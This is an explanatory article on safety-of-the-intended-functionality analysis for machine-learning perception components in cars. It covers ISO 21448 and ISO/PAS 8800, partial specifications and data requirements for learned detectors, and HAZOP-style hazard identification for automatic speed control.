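# Safety analysis of the intended function of machine-learning components: identifying hazards and the harms they cause

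## What the analysis asks and the terms it uses

Safety engineers use safety analysis of the intended function to find the harm that a system can do while every part of it works as designed, either because the design left something out or because the system does its job too poorly in some conditions. They do this analysis before they write safety requirements. It matters most for systems with a machine-learning component, a part whose behaviour engineers fit to data instead of writing it as explicit rules. Most of the published method comes from the car industry, where the central text is the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448.

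A self-driving car might use a camera to film the road, a learned detector to mark the vehicles in each image, and a planning program to brake when a marked vehicle stands in the lane. If a recovery truck has stopped ahead on a motorway, side-on with a low sun behind it, the detector might not mark it. The planning program would then hold the car's speed, and the car would hit the truck and injure a passenger. A mechanic who inspected the car afterwards would find nothing to repair, because the camera and brakes work and the code does exactly what its programmers wrote.

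### From the missed truck to the injury

Engineers describe such an accident as a chain, and several of its links need a circumstance from outside the system:

1. functional insufficiency + triggering condition → output insufficiency
2. output insufficiency → hazardous behaviour of the vehicle → hazard
3. hazard + situation → hazardous event
4. hazardous event + nobody regains control → harm

A functional insufficiency is either a specification insufficiency or a performance insufficiency. A specification insufficiency means that the specification is wrong or incomplete. ISO (2022) gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because its specification omits the sign. A performance insufficiency means that the technology reaches a limit, such as the range of a sensor or the speed of a processor. The detector in the motorway example has a performance insufficiency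 if it detects side-on trucks poorly against the sun. It may also have a specification insufficiency if the people who specified what it should detect did not consider a truck standing across the lane.

An insufficiency can have no effect for years until a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario, activates it. In the truck example, the triggering condition is the side-on truck together with the low sun. In another of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the system's perception, and the triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake. Several conditions can also build up gradually until the car behaves hazardously.

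A technical limit counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour once something triggers it, or if it prevents the system from detecting a driver's foreseeable misuse. Until engineers have established that link, ISO calls the limit a "potential" functional insufficiency. Much of the analysis therefore consists of listing potential insufficiencies and finding out which ones have these effects. A detector that misses bicycles behind a garden fence has a technical limit, but perhaps not a functional insufficiency.

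When the insufficiency is in one element of the system, the first visible effect is a wrong output from that element, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. Whether that output leads to hazardous behaviour depends on the rest of the vehicle. Had the car carried a radar that independently detected the truck, it might have braked anyway. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the predecessor of the current standard, gives a similar example: a detection algorithm recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then discards the object because no pedestrian moves that fast. A separate braking system with its own sensing mitigates the collision. An insufficiency that leads to hazardous behaviour on its own is a single-point insufficiency, and one that does so only together with insufficiencies in other elements is a multiple-point insufficiency. The detector's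 miss rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the car is.

Hazardous behaviour is something the whole vehicle does, such as failing to brake. The hazard is the potential source of harm that this behaviour creates, in this case the possibility of hitting a stopped vehicle. A hazardous event is a hazard in a situation where it can do damage. For example, needless hard braking is a hazardous event when a lorry is close behind, but not on an empty road, where it hurts nobody. The course page *ISO 26262 용어* ("ISO 26262 terms") gives the car industry's definition of harm as physical injury or damage to the health of persons. Other sectors sometimes also count damage to property or the environment.

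A person can often still step in between the hazardous event and the harm. In a Level 2 system the car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. ISO classes falling asleep at the wheel as indirect misuse because it makes a steering error harder to control or its consequences worse, but does not cause the error. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a city, can itself set off the hazardous behaviour, so engineers treat it as a possible triggering condition. ISO works through a case with two insufficiencies. The perception system can produce a wrong path, and the driver-monitoring camera can fail to detect inattention. Harm then requires an inattentive driver and conditions that trigger both insufficiencies, all in the same scenario.

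The analysis aims to rule out unreasonable risk, not every possible harm from a car. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and a risk is unreasonable when people judge it unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers have to turn this social judgement into criteria they can check.

### Functional safety and SOTIF

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems in cars, covers functional safety, which is the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions. Malfunctions include broken sensors and bugs that make a program depart from its specification. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which its scope statement defines as "the absence of unreasonable risk due to a hazard caused by functional insufficiencies". Such a hazard can arise without any malfunction.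 Under the definition in ISO 26262, a hazard has to come from "malfunctioning" behaviour. ISO 21448 words its own definition almost identically but puts "hazardous" in place of "malfunctioning".

According to the scope statement of the 2022 edition, an insufficiency can lie in the specification of the function for the whole vehicle, or in the specification or performance of the electrical and electronic elements that carry it out. The standard covers functions whose safety depends on a correct picture of the situation, when that picture comes from complex sensors and algorithms. Typical cases are emergency braking and driving automation from Level 1, where the driver and the system share control of the car's motion, to Level 5, full automation. The standard excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cyberattacks, deliberate abuse and harm from the sensor technology itself, such as eye damage from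 a laser. It also excludes airbags and stability control, because engineers already have well-trusted ways of designing and testing them.

A single feature can need both SOTIF analysis and analysis under other standards. Designers of an emergency-braking system may limit how hard it can brake, so that a false detection does less damage. Under the 2019 text, this limit is part of the intended behaviour, and engineers consider it when they analyse the SOTIF hazard. If the software fails to enforce the limit, standards such as ISO 26262 cover that failure.

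ISO concedes that a detector which misses trucks could be said to have a systematic fault, a built-in error of the kind that ISO 26262 already covers. It handles such cases separately because the remedies differ and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe, so engineers look for deviations from it. The missed truck involves no such deviation. This justifies two sets of measures, but it does not sharply separate two kinds of cause, and with learned components the distinction can be hard to draw. If an annotator forgot to mark some of the trucks in the training images, one engineer might call that a development error and another the origin of a performance insufficiency. The early steps of the analysis do not depend on settling the matter. A failure to brake looks the same from outside whatever its cause, and ISO noted in 2019 that the process for identifying hazards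 is similar under both standards for that reason.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that lead from one scene to the next. ISO sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether the system can behave hazardously in them. The 2019 text had "safe" and "unsafe"; Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, give the newer wording, "not hazardous" and "hazardous". Each of the four classes calls for different work:

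| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Preserve this class and enlarge it | Shrink it: improve the function or restrict its use, then test |
| **Unknown** | No work; ISO lists the class for completeness | Search for such scenarios with acceptable effort; each find becomes a known hazardous scenario |

The truck against the sun is at first an unknown hazardous scenario. It becomes known once an analyst thinks of it or a test driver encounters it, but the car is still as dangerous as before. The scenario stops being hazardous only after a change, such as training on more images of such trucks, adding a radar, or adding a rule that switches the function off when the sun is low. With a learned component, the change also has to be checked, because retraining can worsen performance in scenarios that the old model handled well. Under the 2019 text, developers retest, at every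 release, the triggering conditions that have already produced hazardous behaviour.

ISO offered the four classes as a mental model in which the size of each class represents its share of all scenarios. Nobody can measure the share that is unknown and hazardous. Developers can only argue that the car will rarely meet such scenarios, using evidence from systematic analysis, design measures, established practice and experiments. Making that argument is the hardest part of SOTIF, and a good hazard analysis helps mainly by identifying unknown hazardous scenarios before a car meets them on the road.

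### The order of the work

Under ISO 21448, engineers first specify what the function is for, when it is active, how much authority it has over the car, which sensors it uses and what limits they already know of. Next they identify the hazards, evaluate the risk and set the acceptance criterion, which defines what counts as no unreasonable risk for the whole system, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. If no credible harm can follow, they need not improve the function. Otherwise they look for the causes, which are the insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.

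The developers then improve a sensor or algorithm, restrict the function, add a handover to the driver, or add a measure against misuse. Next, they plan their tests and evaluate the known scenarios and, as far as they can, the unknown ones. They weigh the remaining risk before recommending release, and they monitor the car once customers are driving it. They update the specification with whatever they learn, and usually repeat these steps several times during a project.

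The safety analysis of the intended function covers the first three steps: specification, hazards and causes. The later steps of changes, testing, release and operation build on its results with their own methods. For example, engineers use the acceptance criterion to derive how many errors each component may make.

ISO covers hazards and their causes in separate clauses. In the hazard step, engineers consider only the consequences of a behaviour and leave its causes until later. A team can therefore judge how bad a failure to brake would be before anyone knows what might cause it, and even before anyone has trained a model.

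### The standards and their revision

ISO published the first version, ISO/PAS 21448, in January 2019. A PAS is a publicly available specification, which ISO issues when an industry needs guidance before a full standard is ready. ISO wrote it for emergency systems and for automation at Levels 1 and 2, and warned that higher levels might need additional measures. The full standard replaced it in June 2022. ISO extended the scope to every level of driving automation, reworked the definitions to clarify the hazard model and added a clause on operation. It also changed the term "triggering event" to "triggering condition", and added a separate row for the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms to the overview of accident causes and the standards that cover them.

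ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), in December 2024. It covers AI elements in vehicles and concentrates on machine learning, without going into particular methods such as deep neural networks. It addresses insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, so it includes concerns from both SOTIF and functional safety. A month later, the British standards body BSI published a worked case on a learned object detector, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025).

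As of early December 2026, ISO has marked both documents for revision. According to ISO, the decision to revise ISO 21448 dates from 14 October 2025, and the study of a working draft for the second edition began on 3 July 2026. ISO still lists the 2022 scope statement for the draft.

On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two projects that concern the future of ISO/PAS 8800: ISO/AWI 8800-1, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, and ISO/AWI 8800-2, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*. Both are to become full International Standards. Part 1 will define the vocabulary, and Part 2 will set general requirements that later parts can refine for specific methods such as machine learning. Both are at stage 20.00, which means only that a committee has entered them in its work programme. ISO/AWI 8800-2 is easy to confuse with an abandoned project, ISO/PWI PAS 8800-2, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial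 intelligence — Part 2*. Catalogues list that project at stage 00.98 since 16 March 2026, which ISO's *International harmonized stage codes* defines as "Proposal for new project abandoned".

The German standards body DIN records in *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* that two companion reports have been in preparation since 2 June 2026. For now, engineers work with the 2022 standard and the 2024 specification, and the definitions may well change.

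### How a supervised model learns

The detector in the motorway example is a supervised model, which means that it learns from examples with the right answer attached. Developers collect $N$ images $x_i$, and annotators draw a box around every vehicle; the boxes are the labels $y_i$. The model is a function $f_w$ that depends on a great many adjustable numbers $w$, called weights. A loss function $L$ gives each prediction a score that rises the further the prediction lies from the label, and a training program changes the weights in small steps to lower the average loss, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i L(f_w(x_i), y_i)$. Nobody writes a rule for recognising a truck. Because training lowers an average, a few dozen images of side-on trucks among a million others hardly affect it, so a model can reach a low loss and still miss nearly all of those trucks. After training, developers count the model's errors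 on images that were not used to train it. A model may do well on the training images and badly on new ones, or respond inconsistently to similar inputs; Patel and colleagues count both among the inherent limits of such systems, along with biased and incomplete data. On the road, the detector attaches a confidence score to each possible object, and the car treats the object as real if the score is above a threshold that the developers choose. A lower threshold gives fewer false negatives, or missed vehicles, but more false positives, which make the car brake for nothing.

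## Stating the intended function of a component trained on data

Before engineers look for hazards, they write down what the system is meant to do. They can state what a programmed part should do as rules. But much of the definition of a part like the truck detector is in images with boxes drawn on them, which gives an analyst far less to work through.

### What the analyst starts from

According to ISO's 2019 text, this written description should cover the function's purpose, use cases, sensors, known limits and the countermeasures to those limits. It should also cover how the function depends on the driver, other road users, the weather and the road. Engineers also record their assumptions about how the function uses what other parts send it and how those parts use what it sends them.

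*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes the intended function of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK is meant to help a driver on country roads by braking when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. Its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate, is deliberately limited to a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h and no other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, either standing still or moving at a constant speed below 15 km/h.

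When SMIRK's radar detects an object, a program calculates the time to collision. If it is under four seconds, a learned detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second learned model rejects images that look unlike the training data, and hand-written rules reject absurd results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detector finds a pedestrian and neither check rejects the result. SMIRK is not designed for people sitting or lying on the road, and its developers assume that another system in the car handles large animals.

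Whether an error is dangerous can depend on how other parts of the system use the output, which a component's error rate does not show. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as unlike the training data, the object stays rejected, whatever later images show, so one wrong rejection of a real pedestrian can prevent braking. The traffic-sign component described by Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, instead sends its detections to a database that follows each sign over many video frames, so a miss in one frame may do no harm.

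The known limits matter because ISO defines intended behaviour as fault-free behaviour, including the "capability limitations" of the technology. In one of ISO's examples, an automated parking system becomes dangerous when a large item sticks out of the open boot. The designers therefore allow automated parking only with the boot closed, and add this condition to the specification.

### Rules that an analyst can negate

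SMIRK's time-to-collision check is ordinary code. It forwards an image to the detector if fewer than four seconds remain before a collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their course and speed. An analyst can derive questions from the wording of this rule. One way is to negate the rule in both directions, by supposing that the program forwards nothing with three seconds left or forwards an image with ten seconds left. The analyst can also check the four-second boundary by asking whether a car travelling at 70 km/h can stop within the distance it covers in that time, about 78 metres, and can negate the assumption by imagining a pedestrian at the roadside who suddenly starts to run.

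The requirement "detect pedestrians" leads an analyst to ask only what happens if the component misses a pedestrian or reports one who is not there. Borg and colleagues name exactly these two hazards, and call the second "ghost braking". Both are worth analysing, but neither prompts the analyst to consider a person in a wheelchair or someone bending down to tie a shoe, because the requirement does not say what a pedestrian is.

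Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, compare a requirement to detect all pedestrians within 10 metres with one to detect obstacles within 10 metres. They argue that engineers can specify the second precisely and program it, using laser or radar sensors and signal processing. It is also stricter, since detecting every obstacle includes detecting every pedestrian. They therefore propose checking, at the start of development, whether programming can acceptably meet a safety requirement, and ruling out machine learning for that requirement if it can.

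The stricter requirement is not always a usable substitute. SMIRK's developers treat emergency braking for a traffic cone as hazardous, so SMIRK has to distinguish cones from people. Salay and Czarnecki give another example, in which a car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which one is a person.

### The definition that lies in the examples

When nobody can fully define a term such as "pedestrian" in writing, developers define it through their choice of training images, labels and loss function, and they may not document these choices. If annotators leave wheelchair users unmarked, training penalises the model for detecting them, and the component learns not to count them as pedestrians. If the loss function counts all misses equally, missing a child just ahead of the car is penalised no more than missing an adult on a distant pavement.

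How annotators draw boxes is part of the definition of a detector's intended function. Hawkins requires them to draw the box around the whole traffic sign, including any hidden part. Another team might reasonably box only the visible part, and its detector would then learn to report a different size and position for the same sign. *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) argues that such decisions need a kind of requirement distinct from general data requirements. It proposes a card for the parties to negotiate the annotation rules and a template for setting them out by scenario.

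A shortage of data can also change the intended function. Hawkins's data set had too few examples of the warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife, so the developers merged those signs into a single class. The component therefore cannot tell these signs apart. This is harmless if the car reacts to all of them in the same way, but somebody has to check that with the engineers who design the reactions.

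### Why a training set is not a specification

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) examined how machine learning fits the functional safety standard, then in its 2011 edition. Under that standard, engineers refine each safety goal into requirements for the system, the software and finally the component, and they verify each step against the one before. An assessor can then trace the code's behaviour back to the hazard it is supposed to prevent. The method depends on a complete specification of the component, as Spanfelner and colleagues had already pointed out.

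A training set breaks this chain. It holds only some of the inputs the component will meet, with no guarantee that they are representative. Unlike the four-second rule, which applies to infinitely many situations, a million images cover only a million cases. Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to the images, and good results on those images show mainly that the fitting worked. Dangerous cases also tend to be rare, so even a representative training set may contain few of them.

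More images might not solve the problem, because some perception tasks may be impossible to specify fully. Salay and colleagues cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people also need examples. This evidence is as much a reason to use machine learning as a reason to be cautious about it. They also concede that the top-level requirement, to identify pedestrians, is complete enough to trace to a hazard. The specification is incomplete at the next level down, where an engineer would normally state how to recognise a pedestrian.

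In the 2018 report, Salay and Czarnecki estimated what the gap costs. They took the verification and testing methods in the software part of ISO 26262, gave highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones, and averaged over the standard's four risk classes:

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the implementation | 50% | 52% |
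| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the implementation | 26% | 97% |

A missing specification therefore removes about half of both kinds of method, while an opaque model mainly makes verification harder. A learned pedestrian detector usually has both problems. The percentages show how many of the recommended methods remain and don't measure how many faults those methods would find.

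### A partial specification of behaviour

Salay and Czarnecki propose replacing the single complete specification with two documents: the strongest partial behavioural specification that engineers can write, and a data set requirements specification.

A partial behavioural specification states something that must hold for every input, even though it does not settle every output. If $F$ is the function that the component computes, with a precondition $pre$ and a postcondition $post$, then for all inputs $I$:

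$$I \models pre \;\Rightarrow\; (I, F(I)) \models post$$

In words, whenever an input satisfies the precondition, the input and its output together must satisfy the postcondition. A complete specification allows exactly one output for each legal input. A partial one allows at least one and may leave several open. For pedestrians, Salay and Czarnecki suggest constraints such as these:

- **Necessary condition:** a pedestrian is less than eight feet tall (about 2.4 metres), so a taller object is not one.
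- **Sufficient condition:** an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing, is a pedestrian.
- **Invariant:** some changes to the image must not change the answer. If $g$ moves the content one pixel to the right, or adds snow, then $F(g(I)) = F(I)$.
- **Constraint from context:** a figure inside a shop window does not count, because it may be a mannequin.

The analyst can now negate these statements. The negated invariant describes a detector that loses a person when snow starts to fall or the person moves slightly to one side. Developers can also use the constraints to select data, guide training, check the finished model and monitor it on the road. For example, when the detector is unsure, a fallback rule could treat every object under eight feet tall as a pedestrian. This would raise many false alarms but still rule out taller objects.

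Salay and Czarnecki say that these rules are very likely to hold, but not certain to. The 2017 paper set the height limit at nine feet. A tall adult with a child on their shoulders comes close to eight, and a filter that uses the lower limit might discard them both. In ISO's example, a similar rule, that no pedestrian moves so fast, caused the system to miss the skateboarder. Each rule engineers add may therefore be another specification insufficiency.

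The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. It defines a pedestrian in terms of legs, arms and a torso, but nobody can fully specify how those look in an array of pixels either. Salay and Czarnecki suggest describing the body in a form closer to the image, such as a wire frame of connected parts. One existing technique, the deformable part model, does this, but it still learns partly from examples. A partial specification therefore leaves less for the examples to define, but they are still needed.

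### Requirements on the data set

The second document says what the data must contain. Salay and Czarnecki ask for sufficient coverage of the inputs, with more examples where an error would be more dangerous. Borg and colleagues and Hawkins both organise their requirements under four criteria:

| Criterion | Pedestrians, in Borg and colleagues | Traffic signs, in Hawkins |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Images show a road within the operational design domain, from the car's viewpoint | All signs are ones found on UK roads |
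| Complete | Distances of 10 to 100 metres; standing still to running at 15 km/h; all angles on an upright person; different degrees of occlusion | Every viable combination of the listed weather, lighting and sign conditions |
| Balanced | Fair representation by gender and age | The same number of samples for each sign |
| Accurate | No box more than 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | The box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it |

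Specifying a data set this way gives it boundaries that an analyst can examine. Borg and colleagues generated their pedestrian images from 4,928 simulated scenarios, with each of eight human figures appearing in 616 combinations of speed, direction and position. The speeds are 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, so no scenario has a pedestrian who stands still throughout. The data requirements include that case, and SMIRK is supposed to brake for it. The size of the data set, about 185 gigabytes, does not reveal the omission. Faults in collecting and labelling data need a separate analysis, which can begin only once somebody has written down what the data should contain.

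The criteria can also conflict. Hawkins's rule requires equal numbers of stop signs and wildlife warnings, whereas Salay and Czarnecki would want more stop signs if missing one is more dangerous. A developer has to choose between the two rules or explain how to combine them.

Researchers also disagree about how far ordinary software testing can help. Testers often divide inputs into classes that should produce similar behaviour, then try cases from each class and at the boundaries between classes. Salay and colleagues say boundary analysis works unchanged, because it does not depend on how the component works inside. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, say that testers cannot apply these methods to statistical machine learning, although they suggest that a list of rules extracted by another algorithm might make it possible.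 Salay and Czarnecki also require a partial specification first, which narrows the disagreement. With that specification, testers can try a detector at 10, 50 and 100 metres, but they cannot assume that a detector that works at 50 metres also works at 55, because a learned model may respond differently to similar inputs.

### The semantic and the syntactic input space

Data requirements need a definition of the component's input space, which is the set of inputs it is supposed to handle. For the traffic-sign component, Hawkins describes both a semantic and a syntactic input space. The semantic input space is the part of the world in which the vehicle must operate safely, including its roads, signs, weather and light. Engineers describe it in an operational design domain specification that follows the structure of the ISO 34503 standard. The syntactic input space is the form of the data the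 component receives about that world, such as the format, size and resolution of the images.

An image at the wrong resolution is a syntactic problem, while a stop sign in thick fog is a semantic one. Engineers can address syntactic problems by standardising the size and light level of an image before the component receives it, and by rejecting an image that is too dark or has dead pixels. A rejection can switch the whole vehicle to a safe state. Engineers cannot prevent fog, so they need suitable training data, another sensor or a restriction on where the car drives.

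Neither definition is final at the start. The syntactic one depends on which camera the vehicle's designers choose. The semantic one could include an almost endless list of road features, and engineers learn only from experiments which of them affect the model. Hawkins settles on six: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to the sign. With three or four levels each, these give 1,728 combinations. If all were possible for each of the 43 sign classes in the original data, one image per case would require more than 74,000 images, but the data set has about 52,000. Choosing the features is a safety decision because the data may contain no examples of a feature that the list omits.

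Testing then shows where the model stops meeting its requirements. In Hawkins's case, the selected model reached the required accuracy up to an artificial haze level of 0.5. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to report such a limit to the team responsible for the whole vehicle, which can restrict the function or add another safeguard. SMIRK's developers found their check for unfamiliar images so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. An analyst working from the original description would have wrongly assumed that the check still covered those objects.

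Safety requirements continue to be refined after release. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving them from the input space definition, the safety analyses, and insufficiencies found in operation.

### Was rule-based perception ever fully specified?

The difficulty of specifying everything a car might meet arguably comes from the open road, not from machine learning. No engineer has ever written a complete specification of this kind, whether the detector was programmed or trained. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) argues that any system operating in an open environment needs a careful definition of its inputs, so this need is not specific to learned systems.

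In their example, a car is passing a row of parked vehicles too fast to stop for a pedestrian who is about to step out between two of them. The specification insufficiency is that the description of the environment omits hidden areas and the people who might be in them. This omission would be just as dangerous in a programmed system, and only the remedy would differ. If the car uses learned models, engineers could require the training data to contain labelled hidden areas. If it uses programmed rules, they could add one that slows the car beside such areas.

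The statistical methods in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) apply largely regardless of the technology, though learned components need extra care over problems such as overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely. The paper also notes that ISO/PAS 8800 shifts the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools.

The objection is right that learned components are not the only ones with incomplete specifications. Salay and colleagues' argument is weaker if it assumes that programmed perception was once completely specified. But a reviewer can read a programmed rule even when it is incomplete. If a programmer wrote that pedestrians are always upright, a reviewer could find that line and ask about people who have fallen over. A trained detector may have the same limitation, but the reviewer has to infer it from the data or discover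 it by testing. Nolte and colleagues accept this difference. They list class labels, the distribution of classes and the coverage of the data as matters specific to AI, along with the difficulty of understanding a model that may have up to trillions of parameters.

Changes to a trained component are also harder to follow. A programmer who edits the rule about upright pedestrians leaves a record of what changed. Retraining can alter how a detector treats people who have fallen over, even if nobody intended it.

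### Requirements that fall behind the model

In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) looked at how companies cope with such changes. Between March and June 2025, they interviewed 13 practitioners from the car industry and three researchers. They use "requirements debt" to mean requirements that are incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date, and that cause more work the longer a team leaves them uncorrected.

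Saeeda and Abraham identify several ways this happens. Developers retrain a model, and the written requirements no longer match what it does, which they call semantic drift. A team adds a capability such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, but does not write down how accurate or fast the prediction must be. A new camera or laser sensor changes the range or resolution, but developers do not update all the design and test documents. Software updates also arrive faster than engineers can validate them, which creates a backlog.

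One machine-learning engineer said the main requirement for system performance was that the system should get worse at one thing only if it improved at something more important. That may be a sensible way to improve a detector overall, but if the new version is better at night and worse with partly hidden pedestrians, a hazard analysis of the old version may rely on an ability the detector has since lost.

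The study shows how requirements fall behind, but not how often they do or whether any accident resulted. The sample is small and centred on the Swedish car industry, and the interviewers asked specifically about changing requirements and their consequences. Saeeda and Abraham recommend that companies keep a list of re-validations still to be done and link each version of the requirements to the corresponding data and model. An analyst could then check whether the written description still matches the detector in the car.

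## Finding hazardous behaviour with guide words

Once engineers have written down what a system should do, they can look for dangerous ways it might do something else. A common method is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which ISO 26262 suggests for this purpose. Engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain developed it for chemical plants in the 1960s, according to *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026).

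The method assumes problems arise when something deviates from the design intent. A team from several disciplines goes through the plant part by part and combines each quantity with a short list of guide words. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) gives the example of a valve, with flow as the quantity and "too much" as the guide word. The team then discusses what could cause too much flow through the valve, what its consequences would be, and which safeguards exist.

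Cars need a different list of guide words because the international HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, has none for the tasks of an automated vehicle, though it suggests 11 and lets analysts adapt them. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, used seven in its study of automated lane centring, which keeps a car on course within its lane: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended, intermittent, incorrect direction, not requested, and locked function. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) also includes "early" and "late", and notes that "more" means nothing for a function with only two possible outputs. The same guide word applied to the same function can have several meanings. For example, "less steering" might mean too small an angle or too slow a turn, and the analyst should record both.

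### Two behaviours of an automatic speed control

Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, apply the method to automatic speed control, which could be adaptive cruise control or the part of a self-driving system that handles speed. They consider two intended behaviours, braking for a stationary vehicle ahead and keeping a safe distance from a moving one.

For the stationary vehicle, an analyst might start with "no", meaning that the car does not brake or stops braking partway. The analyst then asks in which situations this could hurt somebody. Here the behaviour already includes the situation, because a vehicle is standing in the lane and the car will run into it. "Less" leads to the same collision, since the car brakes too gently to stop in time. "More" is dangerous when another vehicle is close behind and its driver cannot react to the sudden braking. "Late" needs no row of its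 own, because a car that starts braking late has failed to brake during the first few seconds when it needed to. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's definition of interrupted braking covers this.

| Intended behaviour | Deviation | Hazardous behaviour | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a stationary vehicle | No braking | Interrupted braking | The car hits the stationary vehicle |
| | Less braking | Insufficient braking | The car hits the stationary vehicle |
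| | More braking | Hard braking | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |
| Keeping a safe distance | No braking | Interrupted braking | The car hits the vehicle in front when that vehicle brakes |
| | More acceleration | Unintended acceleration | The car hits the vehicle in front |
| | More braking | Hard braking | Another vehicle hits the car from behind |

These rows are samples, and some combinations are missing. Insufficient braking appears only for the stationary vehicle, although a car following another can also brake too little. Unintended acceleration is listed only for the moving vehicle, but in Czarnecki and Kuwajima's own model of an interruption, the car speeds up again towards its set speed. A team that tries every guide word on every behaviour will notice such gaps and can fill them or record why a combination does not matter.

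Some deviations are harmless. If the car brakes slightly too gently, it may just stop a little closer to the vehicle ahead. If braking is briefly interrupted, the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. The later assessment of harm determines how long an interruption must last to injure someone.

The team then extends the list of situations across the operational design domain, including its full range of speeds, gradients, curves and road friction. At this stage, the team records only conditions that affect whether the behaviour leads to harm. It includes road friction even if friction has no effect on the camera image, and leaves out an obstacle's colour even if that explains why the detector missed the obstacle. For the recovery truck on the motorway, the analyst would therefore record the car's speed but not the low sun.

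### Starting from the motion of the vehicle

A traditional HAZOP team discusses causes in the same session as consequences. ISO 21448 leaves causes to a later step, which avoids much repeated work. *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* (Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that drifts into the oncoming lane of a two-lane road and lists nine kinds of malfunction that could be responsible, including inaccurate lane detection, bad path planning and a defective wheel. Analysts who start from the car's motion would assess the resulting head-on collision once, rather than once for each kind of malfunction.

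This repetition can greatly increase the number of scenarios. An earlier analysis of a driverless vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder started from 37 malfunctions and 108 scenes, and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. Automatic filtering still left 750 for experts to assess by hand. Graubohm and colleagues found that six deviations describe all 37 malfunctions: the vehicle fails to accelerate, brake or change course when it should, or it does one of these things improperly.

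They also state the argument mathematically. Let $M$ be the set of malfunctioning behaviours, $D$ the set of deviations in the vehicle's motion, and $S$ the set of scenes. Starting from malfunctions gives $|M \times S|$ combinations to examine, and starting from motion gives $|D \times S|$. With 6 deviations instead of 37 malfunctions, the same scenes give about a sixth as many combinations. This loses no hazards, because every malfunction in $M$ produces some deviation in $D$. $D$ can also contain deviations that no single malfunction would cause, which is useful in a SOTIF analysis, where hazards can arise without a malfunction.

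This reasoning holds only if $D$ covers every motion that the vehicle can make. The wheels of Graubohm and colleagues' research vehicles turn by up to 90 degrees, so the vehicles can change course abruptly without the body turning. A list written for ordinary steering might omit this motion. The approach also no longer links each hazard to a function inside the car, so engineers have to establish those links afterwards.

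The team examines only motion, so it can use the same table whether the detector is learned or programmed, since a car that does not brake hits the truck in either case. Salay and colleagues similarly argue that although a learned component may have special kinds of faults, such as bad training data, these can only make wrong outputs more frequent, and most failures of programmed software are wrong outputs too.

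### Where learning makes a difference

The team does have to treat a learned component differently when nobody has written down its intended behaviour, because guide words describe deviations from that behaviour. In the speed control, a written driving policy defines the intended behaviour, even if a learned detector supplies the distance to the vehicle ahead. Salay and colleagues also consider end-to-end systems, in which one network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. The developers of such a system may have only examples of good steering, so the analysts must first write down what the vehicle should do. It is also harder to continue the analysis with NHTSA's procedure, which applies guide words to each function in a list, because an end-to-end network has no separate lane detection or path planning to list.

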